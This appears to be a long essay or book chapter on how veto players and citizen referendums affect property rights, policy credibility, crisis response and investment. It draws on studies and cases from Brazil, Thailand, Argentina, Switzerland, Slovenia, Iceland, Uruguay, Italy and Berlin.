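Justesen (2015), in *Making and Breaking Property Rights*, tested whether the security of property depends more on the number of veto players or on whether a government answers to large groups in society. Accountability to large groups was linked to better protection of property, but Justesen found no particular effect of dividing power between veto players. Veto players may still make good protection more valuable once a country has it. Justesen and Kurrild-Klitgaard (2013), in *Institutional interactions and economic growth*, found that property rights did more for growth where there were more veto players. One plausible reason is that investors there expect the rights to last.

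### Secure for whom?

The settler colonies that scored well in Acemoglu and Johnson's data included the United States, Canada and Australia. Their institutions protected the settlers' property but not the indigenous peoples who had owned much of the land. So a country can score highly for secure property even if that property is distributed in a deeply unjust way. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson therefore stress "broad-based" property rights, which are more likely when the groups in power want the same protection for most people.

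A veto that helps protect existing property also makes past injustice harder to undo. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred most black South Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. After apartheid, a rule that protected every existing title absolutely would have preserved the results of that law. Voters may also support expropriation because they think it is fair, as Berlin voters did in 2021 when they backed taking over large landlords' flats.

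South Africa's 1996 constitution is meant to protect owners without ruling out land reform. It allows the state to expropriate property under a general law and for a public purpose or in the public interest, which it defines to include land reform. Compensation must take account of how the owner acquired the property as well as its market value, and a court sets the amount if the two sides can't agree.

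## Evidence that vetoes delay reform and crisis response

Rules that make property secure can also make a failing policy hard to change. Henisz conceded this, citing German labour-market reform and Brazilian fiscal reform as examples. He left it to later research to determine when flexibility matters most.

Brazil's 1988 constitution contained detailed pension rules, so changing them required a three-fifths majority in two separate votes in each chamber. In May 1998, when the government was struggling to control its deficit, a proposed minimum retirement age for private-sector workers won 307 votes in the lower house, one short of the 308 it needed. One of the president's allies had abstained by mistake. Under a simple majority rule, 257 votes would have been enough. Brazil did not adopt such a minimum age until 2019. Voters can cause similar delays, as Slovenia's did when they rejected a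 pension reform in 2011.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Delay is puzzling when almost everyone agrees that the old policy can't last. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explained it as a "war of attrition", a term from biology. In such a war, two animals fight over a prize, and the fight hurts both until one gives up.

In the model, a government's tax revenue suddenly falls. The government covers a share γ of its spending by harmful means, such as printing money, which causes inflation, and borrows the rest. Everyone would be better off if ordinary taxes closed the gap, a change economists call a stabilisation. But two groups, say workers and business owners, disagree over who should pay, and each can block the other's plan. The group that gives in first pays a share α of the new taxes, more than half, and the other pays the rest. Neither group knows how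 badly inflation hurts the other.

A group gives in when the expected gain from waiting a little longer no longer exceeds the cost:

*h* × (2α − 1) = γ × *r* × (θ + ½ − α)

Here *h* is the yearly chance that the other group gives in, and 2α − 1 is the difference between the loser's share of the taxes and the winner's. On the other side, *r* is the interest rate and θ is the extra harm to the group from each unit of money the government raises through inflation.

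With γ at 0.5, *r* at 5% and θ at 1, a group that expects the loser to pay 60% of the taxes concedes once the chance of its rival conceding has fallen to about 11% a year. If the loser will pay 75%, the group holds out until that chance is below 4%. The chance falls over time because a rival that suffered badly from inflation would already have conceded, so each further month of deadlock suggests that the rival can tolerate inflation.

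Delay in this model requires both an unequal burden and uncertainty about each other's costs. If the groups had to share the burden equally, neither would gain by waiting. If they knew each other's costs, the group with the higher costs would give in at once. Some groups may never give in. If the loser must bear 75% of the burden, a group whose θ is below 0.25 would rather live with inflation forever than concede.

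The model also implies that printing more money can bring a stabilisation forward, because it makes waiting more painful. That may be why some countries end hyperinflation sooner than inflation that is merely high. Measures that make inflation bearable, such as wages that rise automatically with prices, delay stabilisation.

Alesina and Drazen's main historical example is France in the 1920s. In autumn 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% for everyone. Conservatives preferred taxes on goods, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists preferred a tax on wealth, so both voted against him. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and investors moved their money abroad. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the budget in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had proposed in 1924. Britain, where the Conservatives dominated after the First World War, closed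 its deficit quickly.

Alesina and Drazen infer that countries stabilise sooner if their institutions make it harder for opposing groups to veto a plan. But the groups that lose their veto may have to pay most of the cost of stabilising. Britain's Conservatives chose measures that favoured their supporters. Poincaré raised taxes on goods and on the lower middle class, and cut taxes sharply for the richest.

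### Which governments stabilise sooner?

In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) tested these predictions on a large sample of rich and developing countries. They found that governments were more likely to end large deficits or high inflation when the executive faced fewer constraints, when one party controlled both the executive and the legislature, and when the ruling majority was large. Stabilisation was also more likely just after an election. Programmes run by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had at best a weak effect.

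A crisis made stabilisation more likely, especially under a strong government. This matters for the case against vetoes because critics worry most about constrained governments in an emergency. The evidence is weaker for another prediction, that stabilisation becomes more likely over time as groups gradually learn who is tougher. Javier Hamann and Alessandro Prati did not find this in their 2002 study of countries with inflation above 40% a year, perhaps because people had learned to live with high inflation.

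These results concern how governments respond to crises, but constrained governments may have fewer crises to begin with. If vetoes make spending steadier, as Fatás and Mihov found, some countries avoid crises that an unconstrained government would be good at ending. Alesina and colleagues warn against concluding that strong governments are better overall, since a society also needs fairness and checks on power. They found that presidential systems stabilise more readily, but Agnello and Sousa found that such systems also have more volatile fiscal policy, so a president who can end a crisis quickly may also be able to cause one.

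### Four countries in the Asian financial crisis

In July 1997 Thailand gave up defending its currency, the baht, and investors soon pulled their money out of several Asian economies. MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, asked why some countries lost more investment than others. He compared four that had similar economies and more or less fixed exchange rates before the crisis. None had looked clearly weaker than the others, and the Philippines, which suffered least, had the lowest credit rating from the magazine *Euromoney*.

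| Country | Veto players | Credit rating in September 1996 (out of 100) | Policy during the crisis | Loss of investment, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least 6 coalition parties | 77 | Rigid | Severe |
| Philippines | 3: the president and two chambers | 62 | Slow but workable | Least severe |
| Malaysia | 1: the ruling party's leadership | 80 | Erratic | Severe |
| Indonesia | 1: President Suharto | 71 | Most erratic | Most severe |

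MacIntyre argues that the risk to investors is U-shaped in the number of veto players. With a single veto player, investors fear sudden policy reversals. A second or third reduces that fear, but beyond some number investors worry more that the government can't act at all. Fitting a straight line between POLCON and investment would miss such a turning point.

Thailand's government depended on a coalition of parties, any of which could threaten to leave. In March 1997 the finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, and the central bank ordered ten weak finance companies to raise more capital within 60 days. Senior members of the government had interests in some of these companies and prevented the order from taking effect. Amnuay resigned in June. His successor announced he was suspending 16 companies, but the second-largest coalition party stopped him from closing them or forcing them to merge. By late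 July the central bank had lent those 16 companies the equivalent of about 10% of the country's yearly output to keep them from failing.

The Philippines also had vetoes, but they didn't apply to everything. The central bank could tighten banking rules without asking Congress, and President Fidel Ramos could order a 25% cut in departments' non-staff spending on his own authority. Where he needed others' consent, progress was much slower. Congress had argued for years over an income tax reform that the IMF required, and passed it only in December 1997. The Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry in November, and Congress took until February to replace it.

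So the Philippines responded fastest in the areas that its veto players did not control. This resembles Keefer and Stasavage's account of central banks, in which vetoes protect an agency's powers but do not apply to each of its decisions. MacIntyre's count of three veto players would be the same for a system in which three bodies must approve everything.

At the other extreme, Suharto's government closed 16 banks in November 1997, and one of his sons was soon operating a bank again under another name. Early in 1998 Suharto promoted a plan to fix the Indonesian currency rigidly to the dollar, then dropped it. Malaysia's government restricted share trading in August 1997 and lifted the restrictions within weeks. It cut spending that December, raised it again the following summer, and in September 1998 imposed controls on moving money out of the country.

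The four cases fit the U-shape well, but MacIntyre admits that so few can't prove it. Malaysia and Indonesia each had one veto player but fared very differently. He explains that Malaysia's prime minister had to keep his party's support, whereas nobody in Suharto's party could restrain him. Another possibility is that the two leaders relied on different supporters, who wanted different remedies. The Philippines had also built up less short-term foreign debt than Thailand, partly because it returned to international capital markets only in 1993.

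The choice of years also matters, because MacIntyre's figures end in 1998. In 1999 Malaysia's economy grew by about 6% and the Philippines' by about 3%. This doesn't refute him, because economies that fall further have more room to recover. But a government that can change course quickly may do badly at the start of a crisis and better later, once it finds a policy that works.

### Vetoes or accountability?

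Apanard Angkinand and Thomas Willett (2008) later looked for the U-shape in a larger sample, using banking crises in emerging economies. They found support for it, as output losses were larger where governments had very few or very many veto players. This is better evidence than a comparison of four neighbouring countries, though countries at the two extremes may differ from the rest in other ways.

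Satyanath, Hicken and Sergenti (2005), in *Political Institutions and Economic Performance*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to obstacles to policy change. They studied how countries recovered after a crisis forced them to devalue their currencies. Growth afterwards was more robustly associated with how large a part of society the chief executive had to answer to than with these obstacles.

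A leader who needs the support of a few bankers has a reason to rescue their banks at everyone else's expense, while one who needs millions of votes has more reason to restore growth. Thailand's crisis can also be read this way, with its finance companies surviving because the politicians with a veto answered to them or owned part of them. Six parties with no stake in the companies might have agreed to close them in March.

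Accountability and vetoes are hard to separate in practice because democracies tend to have more of both. Satyanath and colleagues' finding also concerns recovery from one kind of shock, so it is weak evidence on whether a power plant's owner can trust a tariff promised for thirty years. But it is consistent with Justesen's finding that accountability to large groups protects property more reliably than dividing power between veto players.

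### When the existing policy is bad

The power plant example assumed that the existing tariff was good for the investor, so a veto helped her by blocking cuts. If the existing tariff is too low, a veto can deter her by blocking increases. Suppose the law sets a tariff that returns only 90 on a plant costing 100, and there is a 40% chance that the next government will want to raise the return to 130. An investor who must decide today expects 0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 90 = 106, and builds. If a veto holder blocks half of all changes, the chance of the higher tariff falls to 20% and the expected return to 98, so she does not build.

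Consistent with this example, research on more than 100 developing countries between 1970 and 2014 found that political constraints attracted foreign investors where policy was already friendly to them. Where policy was hostile, constraints had little benefit and may even have deterred investment. This would explain why democracies seem to have gained an advantage in attracting foreign firms only after governments around the world began to welcome them. The result held after accounting for how much foreign investment a country already had, which might itself make policy friendlier.

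The finding suggests that the economic reforms and stronger constraints that coincided in Besley and Mueller's data may have worked together to raise investment. Reform may have made the policy attractive while constraints made it likely to last.

Touchton (2023), in *Government Checks and Balances, Policy Credibility, and Foreign Direct Investment*, reached a similar conclusion, using the World Bank's rule-of-law ratings to judge whether a country had anything worth protecting. His data cover 182 countries from 1996 to 2022. He matched country-years that were similar in factors such as trade openness and recent growth but had different POLCON scores, then compared foreign investment a year later. The table converts his estimates into percentages, assuming he used natural logarithms.

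| Countries compared | High constraints, against all others | Low constraints, against all others |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% less investment | No significant difference |
| Rule of law above average | No significant difference | 99% less |
| Rule of law below average | 59% less | 3.2 times as much |

The 99% figure is hard to believe. It probably reflects a small number of unusual states that have a good rule-of-law rating but an almost unchecked executive. The estimate for highly constrained countries with a weak rule of law, −0.90 before conversion, is more plausible and more important for the argument.

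"High" constraints here means a POLCON score above about 0.43. The United States averaged 0.40, so it mostly falls in the comparison group, along with dictatorships. The figures are therefore evidence about systems with unusually many checks, such as parliaments divided between several parties, and weaker evidence about the effect of having some checks rather than none.

Touchton's other tests gave less clear results. When he followed countries over time, he found no significant relation between constraints and foreign investment, and one of these models covered only 52 countries. Models that combined constraints with the rule of law supported his argument, but each covered only 20 to 29 countries. He also acknowledges another explanation for the matched results. Where courts are weak, an unchecked ruler can offer a foreign company special terms that a parliament would refuse. The investment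 would then come from favouritism rather than useful reform.

His main example is Liberia, where more than half of the population has no legal title to their land. Since 2014, legislators have introduced more than 25 bills that he counts as attempts to improve property rights, including agreements with foreign mining companies. He blames a divided House and Senate for stalling them for years. One of the most important, the Land Rights Act, passed in 2018. Liberia's vetoes therefore delayed that reform by about four years but did not prevent it, and the law is now harder to repeal.

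Touchton concludes that a country should establish property rights first and constrain its government afterwards. But an unconstrained ruler may not want to do either. England's Parliament gained its powers in the 1690s because the king needed money, and a ruler who already has enough money can put off accepting constraints indefinitely.

### How vetoes can keep a reform going

Evidence from the former communist countries casts doubt on the claim that vetoes prevent reform. In 1998 the political scientist Joel Hellman pointed out that the strongest opponents of further reform were often people who had gained from its first stage. In Russia, for example, traders could buy oil at low, controlled domestic prices and sell it abroad at world prices. They liked being free to export but did not want domestic prices freed too. Hellman found that reform had gone further where governments were coalitions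 and leaders were less secure in office.

Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky (2010) built a model of how veto players might help reform. In it, narrow interest groups prefer a partial reform to a complete one and try to persuade politicians to stop halfway. Additional veto players can weaken these groups, which then have to persuade more politicians. Gehlbach and Malesky reported evidence from former communist countries that fits this argument.

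A simple example, separate from their model, shows when this can work. Suppose a law already says that all prices will be freed in two years, and oil traders would gain 30 by stopping it. Each veto player wants 12 to agree to an amendment. If there is one veto player, the traders pay 12 and stop the reform. If there are three, they would have to pay 36, so they give up. But if freeing the prices required a new law, the traders could block it by paying any one of the three. The veto players protect the reform only because parliament has already made its completion the status quo.

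The effect of veto players is hard to separate here from that of the prospect of joining the European Union, which required extensive reform. Poland, the Baltic states and their neighbours had many veto players and hoped to join, while much of Central Asia had few veto players and no such prospect. Still, the first group shows that countries with many veto players can reform quickly and extensively, at least when most of those players want it.

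### Volatile and rigid at once

The same government can suffer from both volatility and rigidity, though MacIntyre places them at opposite ends of a scale. Thailand's cabinet, his example of paralysis, withdrew a petrol tax in October 1997, three days after announcing it. Pablo Spiller and Mariano Tommasi describe a much longer case in *The Institutional Foundations of Public Policy in Argentina* (2007).

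They argue that Argentine politicians had little reason to make lasting bargains. Provincial party leaders decided who could stand for Congress, and most members served only one term. Presidents often replaced judges or added new ones, as Carlos Menem did in 1990 when he enlarged the Supreme Court from five to nine members. A politician who made a concession could not count on getting anything in return later, and had no strong court or civil service to enforce the deal.

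Policy in Argentina was therefore volatile where a new government could change it easily. Where politicians feared being cheated, they wrote rigid rules to constrain each other. For example, the 1994 constitution called for a new system of dividing tax revenue between the national government and the provinces by the end of 1996, but every province had to approve it. Decades later there was still no agreement.

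A 1991 law fixed Argentina's currency at one dollar. It ended years of extreme inflation, which fell from more than 1,000% in 1990 to about 4% in 1994. Because only Congress could change the rate, people trusted it enough to save and borrow in dollars. But when Brazil devalued in January 1999, Argentine exports became expensive and the government could not respond by letting its currency fall. The country was already in a recession, which lasted until 2002.

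In 2001, as savers began to withdraw their money, Argentina's Congress passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable. A few months later the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. In early 2002 it abandoned the fixed exchange rate and converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar, well below the market rate. Savers had relied on laws guaranteeing both the exchange rate and their deposits, but the government broke both promises once keeping them became too costly.

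Spiller and Tommasi's explanation fits the earlier argument that veto players can combine stability with flexibility if they expect to deal with each other for years. Argentina had many veto players, but few stayed in office long enough to return a favour.

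## What referendum records show about citizen vetoes

Unlike Argentina's politicians, voters don't leave office, and no president can dismiss them. They will still be paying taxes and electricity bills when a thirty-year tariff promise runs out. But like England's Parliament after 1688, voters protect a promise only if most of them want to keep it.

### What a majority gains by breaking a promise

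Most people own less capital than the average, because a few people own a great deal. Suppose five voters earn 0, 10, 20, 40 and 130 from their investments. A 50% tax on these earnings raises 100, and the government pays 20 to each voter. The first three voters gain, the fourth breaks even and the richest loses 45. Once the money is invested, a majority will vote for the tax.

The majority may still regret having this power. If savers had foreseen the tax and invested only half their money, all earnings would have halved. The middle voter would have ended up with 15, compared with 20 if nobody had been able to impose the tax.

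Persson and Tabellini (1994), in *Representative Democracy and Capital Taxation*, studied this problem with a model in which voters earn different amounts from capital and from work. In one version they vote on the tax directly, and in the other they elect a representative who chooses it. In both versions, voters will tax capital too heavily unless they have some way to commit themselves. Elections can provide one, because the middle voter can choose a representative who dislikes capital taxes more than she does, and she can't change her mind until the next election.

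A citizen initiative would undo this arrangement, because voters could enact the tax themselves as soon as the money was invested. A citizen veto would leave it intact, because a representative who dislikes the tax would never propose it. But a veto would not stop a representative who wants the tax, because the majority that gains from it would approve it. In the model, therefore, a citizen veto should do investors little harm, but it should also give them little protection on this kind of question.

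Real voters may have reasons outside the model to protect investors. They may fear for their jobs or own shares through a pension fund. In the power plant example, if there is a 50% chance that the government tries to cut the tariff, voters need to reject only slightly more than one in seven attempted cuts for the investor to build.

### The Swiss optional referendum

Switzerland has the longest national record of a citizen veto. Opponents of a new law have 100 days after its official publication to collect 50,000 signatures, less than 1% of the electorate. Eight of the 26 cantons can also demand a vote. A simple majority of those voting then decides, according to the Swiss parliamentary library's guide, *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024).

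Opponents challenge few Swiss laws. Swissinfo, the country's international broadcaster, reports that about 6% of parliament's decisions have gone to a vote since 1874. From 1874 to 2021, voters decided 200 challenges and upheld parliament in 116 (58%). The share of acts challenged varies from year to year. Année Politique Suisse, a yearbook of Swiss politics, reports about 4% a year from 2015 to 2017 and 11% in 2019.

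The Parlamentsbibliothek's *Das Schweizer Parlament in Grafiken* (2023) gives a fuller count for the parliament of 2019 to 2023. Of the 224 acts open to challenge, 17 went to a referendum. Voters had approved 12 and rejected four by December 2023, and they rejected the last, a reform of occupational pensions, in September 2024. In total, they rejected five of the 224 acts, or about 2%.

This low figure probably understates the veto's influence, since it excludes laws that nobody drafted because they would have lost. Swiss governments consult parties, cantons and interest groups before they send a bill to parliament, and drop or soften proposals that a strong group threatens to challenge. The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the referendum had thereby turned Swiss politics into a system of negotiation.

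Parliament may also have become better at judging what voters will accept. DeFacto (2023), a Swiss political science platform, reports that parliament lost 59% of federal votes in the nineteenth century and 19% since 2000. These figures cover all types of federal vote, including votes on constitutional amendments, so they only roughly describe the optional referendum.

The four acts that voters had rejected by the end of 2023 do not suggest a special concern for investors. One was a climate law and another a package of subsidies for the media. The other two, rejected in 2022, would have cut taxes on capital by abolishing a duty on newly issued shares and a withholding tax on interest from Swiss bonds. Those two votes disappointed investors who hoped for lower taxes, though they changed nothing for investors who had planned around the existing ones.

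The veto has also kept out investors who wanted to enter a market. In September 2002 about 53% of voters rejected a law that would have opened the electricity market to competition, which protected the local monopolies that already owned the networks. Large customers did not gain the right to choose their supplier until 2009.

Voters can delay social policy for decades. A constitutional amendment of 1945 required the federal government to set up maternity insurance. Voters rejected proposals for it in 1984, 1987 and 1999, and accepted one only in 2004, 59 years after the amendment.

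Several important decisions are exempt from the veto. Voters can't challenge the federal budget, or ordinances that the government issues under existing law. Parliament can also declare a law urgent and bring it into force at once. If an urgent law lasts a year or less, voters can't challenge it. If it lasts longer and has a basis in the constitution, opponents can demand a vote, but a rejected law stays in force until a year after parliament passed it.

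These exemptions mattered to investors in March 2023, when the bank Credit Suisse was close to failure. The government used emergency ordinances to help a rival, UBS, take it over, and the financial regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds. Voters had no say in either decision. In October 2025 a federal court ruled that the write-off lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator appealed.

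The Swiss figures allow a rough estimate of how such a veto would affect the power plant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government tries to cut the tariff. If voters stop 2% of cuts, the same share as for Swiss acts overall, the risk of a cut falls only to 49% and nobody builds. But the owner has a strong reason to pay for a signature campaign. If a challenge is certain and voters reject 42% of challenged cuts, the share of challenged acts they have rejected since 1874, the risk falls to 29%. The expected return is then 109.7 and the investor builds.

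The second calculation is probably too favourable, because few challenged laws offer most voters a direct saving on a monthly bill. But it shows why the rules for calling a vote matter, since an owner who can't raise the signatures gets no protection.

### Voter approval, debt and borrowing costs

Most statistical studies of voter-approval requirements concern public finance. Lars Feld and Gebhard Kirchgässner (2001) compared about 130 of the largest Swiss towns and found lower public debt per person where residents had to approve budget deficits. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann (2011) followed the cantons from 1890 to 2000, so they could account for lasting differences between them, such as some being thriftier than others. They estimated that a mandatory referendum on large spending items lowered a canton's spending by about 12%.

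These studies suggest that voters restrain spending and borrowing. They do not measure policy volatility, and a town with low debt can still change its rules every year. Lower debt may still reassure lenders, since a government that owes little has less reason to default.

Bond yields are a more direct measure of lenders' trust. Poterba and Rueben (1999), in *State Fiscal Institutions and the U.S. Municipal Bond Market*, studied 40 American states between 1973 and 1995. Every six months, an insurance company asked 20 to 25 bond traders what yield they would expect on a twenty-year bond backed by each state's general revenue. Since the bonds were otherwise alike, differences in yield mainly reflected how risky the traders thought each state was.

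Poterba and Rueben compared states with different budget rules, adjusting for unemployment, income, debt and other factors. They counted a limit on revenue or spending as "binding" if a simple majority of the legislature could not override it. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Rule | Difference in the state's yield | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limit on revenue | +17.6 basis points | Yes |
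| Binding limit on spending | −7.1 basis points | Yes |
| Restriction on issuing debt | −5.4 basis points | No |
| Weak rules against deficits | +8.4 basis points | No |

On a debt of $1 billion, 17.6 basis points cost a state $1.76 million a year. The two significant results have opposite signs, although both rules constrain the government. A spending limit stops the state from committing money it may need to pay interest. A revenue limit stops it from raising taxes when it runs short, which makes default more likely. Seventeenth-century English lenders faced the same risk when the tax backing a loan raised too little.

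The effect of revenue limits also grew with unemployment. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the yield of a state with a binding revenue limit rose by about 5 basis points more than that of a similar state without one. Traders seem to have worried about the limit mainly when the state was likely to need more tax revenue.

However, the estimate fell from 25 basis points for 1973–89 to less than 5 for 1990–95, when it was no longer statistically significant. Poterba and Rueben suggest that investors may have become used to revenue limits, or that bond insurance had made those limits less important. States also choose their own rules, so cautious voters might produce both a spending limit and a low yield. Poterba and Rueben tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, but the results were too imprecise to help.

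These figures also do not isolate the effect of requiring voters' approval. In ten states voters could lift a constitutional ceiling on debt, and in three others, including New York, they had to approve any new debt. Poterba and Rueben grouped these states with others that had different restrictions, such as requiring a supermajority vote in the legislature. They did not separately estimate the effect of revenue limits that voters could lift. The traders' survey also lacked data for ten states, including Colorado, where a 1992 amendment requires voters to approve tax increases.

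Another study does separate voter approval from legislative approval, though it measures debt and not yields. Kiewiet and Szakaly (1996), in *Constitutional Limitations on Borrowing*, found that states requiring a referendum to issue guaranteed debt had less of it than states requiring a legislative supermajority. This fits the idea that legislators can trade votes for projects in their districts more easily than millions of voters can. But Poterba and Rueben note that states with debt restrictions also rely more on other kinds of borrowing, such as bonds repaid from tolls or fees, so some of the debt may have shifted to those forms.

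Voters themselves wrote several of the rules that worried lenders. The Public Policy Institute of California (1999), which published further work by Poterba and Rueben, gives the example of Proposition 13. Californians passed this initiative in 1978, and part of it requires a two-thirds legislative majority for new taxes. More recently, Pathak's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Fiscal Institutions Public Expenditures and Debt*, estimated that states with supermajority requirements pay 18 to 21 basis points more on their bonds. In these cases an initiative created a legislative veto that raised borrowing costs.

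No published study seems to test directly whether a citizen veto raises private investment. The cross-country studies can't, because POLCON and similar indices leave voters out. The nearest evidence may be from Feld and Marcel Savioz (1997), who found that output was about 5% higher in Swiss cantons where voters had a say over the budget. But they measured overall economic performance rather than private investment, and richer cantons may have adopted such rules for other reasons.

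### Slovenia's pension vote

A single case can show how investors reacted to a vote, though other events usually happened at the same time. These four votes differ in what stayed in force after voters said no.

| Vote | Proposal | Share against | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, December 1992 | Allow the partial sale of state companies | About 72% | State ownership |
| Iceland, March 2010 | Repay Britain and the Netherlands for lost deposits | About 98% of valid votes | No agreement to pay |
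| Iceland, April 2011 | Repay them on easier terms | About 60% | No agreement to pay |
| Slovenia, June 2011 | Raise the retirement age | About 72% | The old pension rules |

Slovenia's parliament passed its pension reform in December 2010. According to RTÉ's *Slovenians reject vote on retirement age*, the law would have gradually raised the minimum retirement age to 65, from 57 for women and 58 for men. Trade unions demanded a referendum. Before the result, analysts warned that a rejection could hurt Slovenia's credit rating and lead to an early election.

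Voters rejected the pension reform on 5 June 2011 on a turnout of about 40%, according to Eurofound, a European Union research agency. They rejected two other government laws the same day. In April, 80% of voters had opposed a law on temporary work, which observers took as a vote of no confidence in the government. Some people therefore used the veto to punish an unpopular government, whatever they thought of the pension rules.

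The warnings soon seemed to come true. The government lost a confidence vote in September, and by the end of October all three main agencies had cut Slovenia's rating by one notch. The yield on its ten-year bonds rose from about 5% in the summer to about 7% in November.

The referendum was only one of several possible causes. OSW (2011), a Warsaw research centre, noted that growth had slowed to about 1% and that public debt had doubled as a share of national income since 2008. It linked the fall of the government to a dispute within the coalition over pensions. The euro crisis also worsened that autumn. Spain, which had held no such vote, paid almost 7% on new ten-year bonds in November. Slovenian banks also held many bad loans and needed a costly rescue two years later.

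The reform might not have satisfied lenders. IPE, a magazine for pension funds, quoted the IMF's view that the reform was a step in the right direction but insufficient in the long run. The vote seems to have removed one source of future savings and weakened a government already in trouble, but nobody can say how much of the rise in yields the vote caused.

Slovenia's veto of pension reform also secured the state's promise to people close to retirement, who had planned their lives around the old rules. But leaving pensions unreformed made it harder for the state to repay its debts, as bondholders were relying on it to do.

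The delay was short. In December 2012 parliament passed another reform that also raised the retirement age to 65. The unions accepted it, and nobody forced a referendum. That month the constitutional court barred referendums on two laws for dealing with failing banks and managing state companies, because delaying them could do harm in a crisis.

In May 2013 parliament amended the constitution by 86 votes to none. The upper house and a third of the deputies lost the power to call a referendum, which now requires a request from 40,000 voters. The amendment also barred referendums on laws about taxes, carrying out the budget, and urgent matters of security or disaster relief. Voters can now reject a law only if a majority votes against it and that majority includes at least a fifth of the electorate.

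The pension reform would still have failed under that last rule. Turnout was 40% and 72% of voters rejected it, so about 29% of the electorate voted against it. The temporary-work law would also have failed, with about 27% against. The new threshold mainly stops small, determined groups from defeating a law that most people ignore.

Slovenian yields fell sharply in 2014, but the amendment accounts for little of the drop. The government had put billions of euros into its banks in December 2013, and borrowing costs were falling across southern Europe.

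### Iceland and the Icesave debt

Iceland's case began with the collapse of the bank Landsbanki in October 2008. Landsbanki had taken deposits from British and Dutch savers through an online account called Icesave. The British and Dutch governments repaid the savers and asked Iceland to reimburse about €3.9 billion, or more than €12,000 for each Icelander.

Iceland's parliament narrowly accepted a repayment plan at the end of 2009. About a quarter of the electorate signed a petition against it, and in January 2010 President Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson refused to sign the law. Under the constitution, his refusal sent the law to a referendum. The rating agency Fitch cut Iceland to below investment grade the day he refused, two months before the vote.

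After the first defeat, Britain and the Netherlands offered better terms, cutting the average interest rate from 5.55% to a little over 3%. Parliament accepted these terms by a large majority, but the president again refused to sign, and voters again said no. Moody's, another agency, had warned that it would probably cut Iceland's rating if voters rejected the deal, but it left the rating unchanged.

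In June 2011, two months after the second vote, Iceland sold $1 billion of five-year bonds at a yield of about 5%. Fitch restored the country's investment-grade rating in February 2012. In January 2013 the court that oversees Iceland's agreement with the European Union ruled that the state had not been obliged to pay the savers. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered what Britain and the Netherlands had paid out.

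The votes therefore did no lasting damage to Iceland's ability to borrow. But Iceland also had loans from the IMF and its Nordic neighbours, a recovering economy, and strict controls that stopped investors from taking money out of the country. Any of these could have offset a loss of trust.

Whether voters broke a promise is also debatable. They refused to take on a disputed new debt, while the government kept paying its existing bondholders. Cox argues that English lenders gained from a similar power, Parliament's veto over loans that it did not intend to fund. Existing creditors may welcome a public that refuses new debts, even if those who hoped to collect them do not.

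### Uruguay's state companies

In 1991 Uruguay's government passed a law allowing it to sell part of several state companies, including the telephone company, ANTEL. Uruguayans can challenge a law within a year of its enactment if a quarter of registered voters support a referendum. Opponents gathered enough support on their second attempt, and in December 1992 voters repealed five of the law's articles.

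The vote kept private investors out of a whole industry, and ANTEL still belongs to the state. In December 2003 about 62% of voters also voted to repeal a law that would have let the state oil company take a private partner. A foreign telephone or oil company considering Uruguay in those years had good reason to call its policy rigid.

The 1992 vote does not seem to have troubled other investors. The main American agencies began to rate Uruguay's government debt only after the vote, so ratings from before and after it cannot be compared, but by 1997 both Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated the debt investment grade. Neighbouring Argentina, by contrast, sold its telephone company in 1990. The government promised the owners tariffs in dollars, but in 2002 it froze utility tariffs in devalued pesos. Uruguay avoided breaking a similar promise partly because its voters had blocked the sale of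 its own telephone company.

### When voters can strike down old laws

Some countries let voters repeal existing laws as well as reject new ones, and a repeal can harm an investor who relies on the old law.

A case in Italy closely resembles the power plant example. Italian citizens can call a referendum to repeal all or part of an existing law. In June 2011 they voted on a rule that let water companies earn an "adequate" return on their invested capital, in practice 7%, which customers paid through their bills. The pipes were already in the ground when about 96% of voters chose to repeal the rule, on a turnout of 55%.

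The regulator later introduced a new tariff formula that covered the cost of finance, and the courts upheld it. Investors therefore recovered part of their losses, but through an official's decision that voters had not foreseen. Voters can still lower a tariff even when a referendum only lets them delete words from a law.

Time limits reduce this danger. A Swiss investor can wait until the 100 days have passed, after which opponents can undo the law only through parliament or an initiative. In Uruguay the wait is up to a year, and in Italy, which sets no such deadline, the risk never quite disappears.

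### Initiatives and the cost of uncertainty

In October 2004, on the same day as a general election, about 65% of Uruguayans approved an initiative that amended the constitution to reserve water supply for the state. Two foreign-owned companies that already ran local water systems had left by the end of 2006, although the government also accused one of them of breaching its contract. Voters had used their veto to block privatisation in 1992, but this initiative reversed privatisations that had already happened.

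Berlin's voters went further in principle, though so far with less effect. On 26 September 2021, about 59% of valid votes backed a resolution asking the city government to take over roughly 240,000 flats from private companies that each owned more than 3,000. The city had estimated compensation at €29 billion to €36 billion, while campaigners put it as low as €7 billion. An owner could therefore expect from about €30,000 to €150,000 per flat.

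The resolution did not bind the government. In June 2023 an expert commission concluded that the city could lawfully take over the flats and pay less than their market value. The governing parties promised only a general law setting out the conditions for such takeovers. In September 2025 the campaigners published their own bill, which they hoped to put to a second, binding vote. By the end of 2025 the city had taken over no flats under the resolution.

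The vote did not deter Vonovia, Germany's biggest landlord, from completing its purchase of Deutsche Wohnen, the company the campaign was named after, for about €19 billion. Most of Deutsche Wohnen's shareholders had accepted the offer by early October 2021. Shortly before the referendum, however, Vonovia had agreed to sell almost 15,000 flats to city-owned companies, partly to ease the political conflict. Construction in Berlin later slowed, but interest rates and building costs were rising across Germany, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the vote had an effect.

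The youth wing of Switzerland's Social Democrats launched a popular initiative for a 50% federal tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, to pay for climate policy. The initiative also called for measures to stop people from avoiding the tax by moving abroad. On 30 November 2025, about 78% of voters rejected it, and it failed in every canton.

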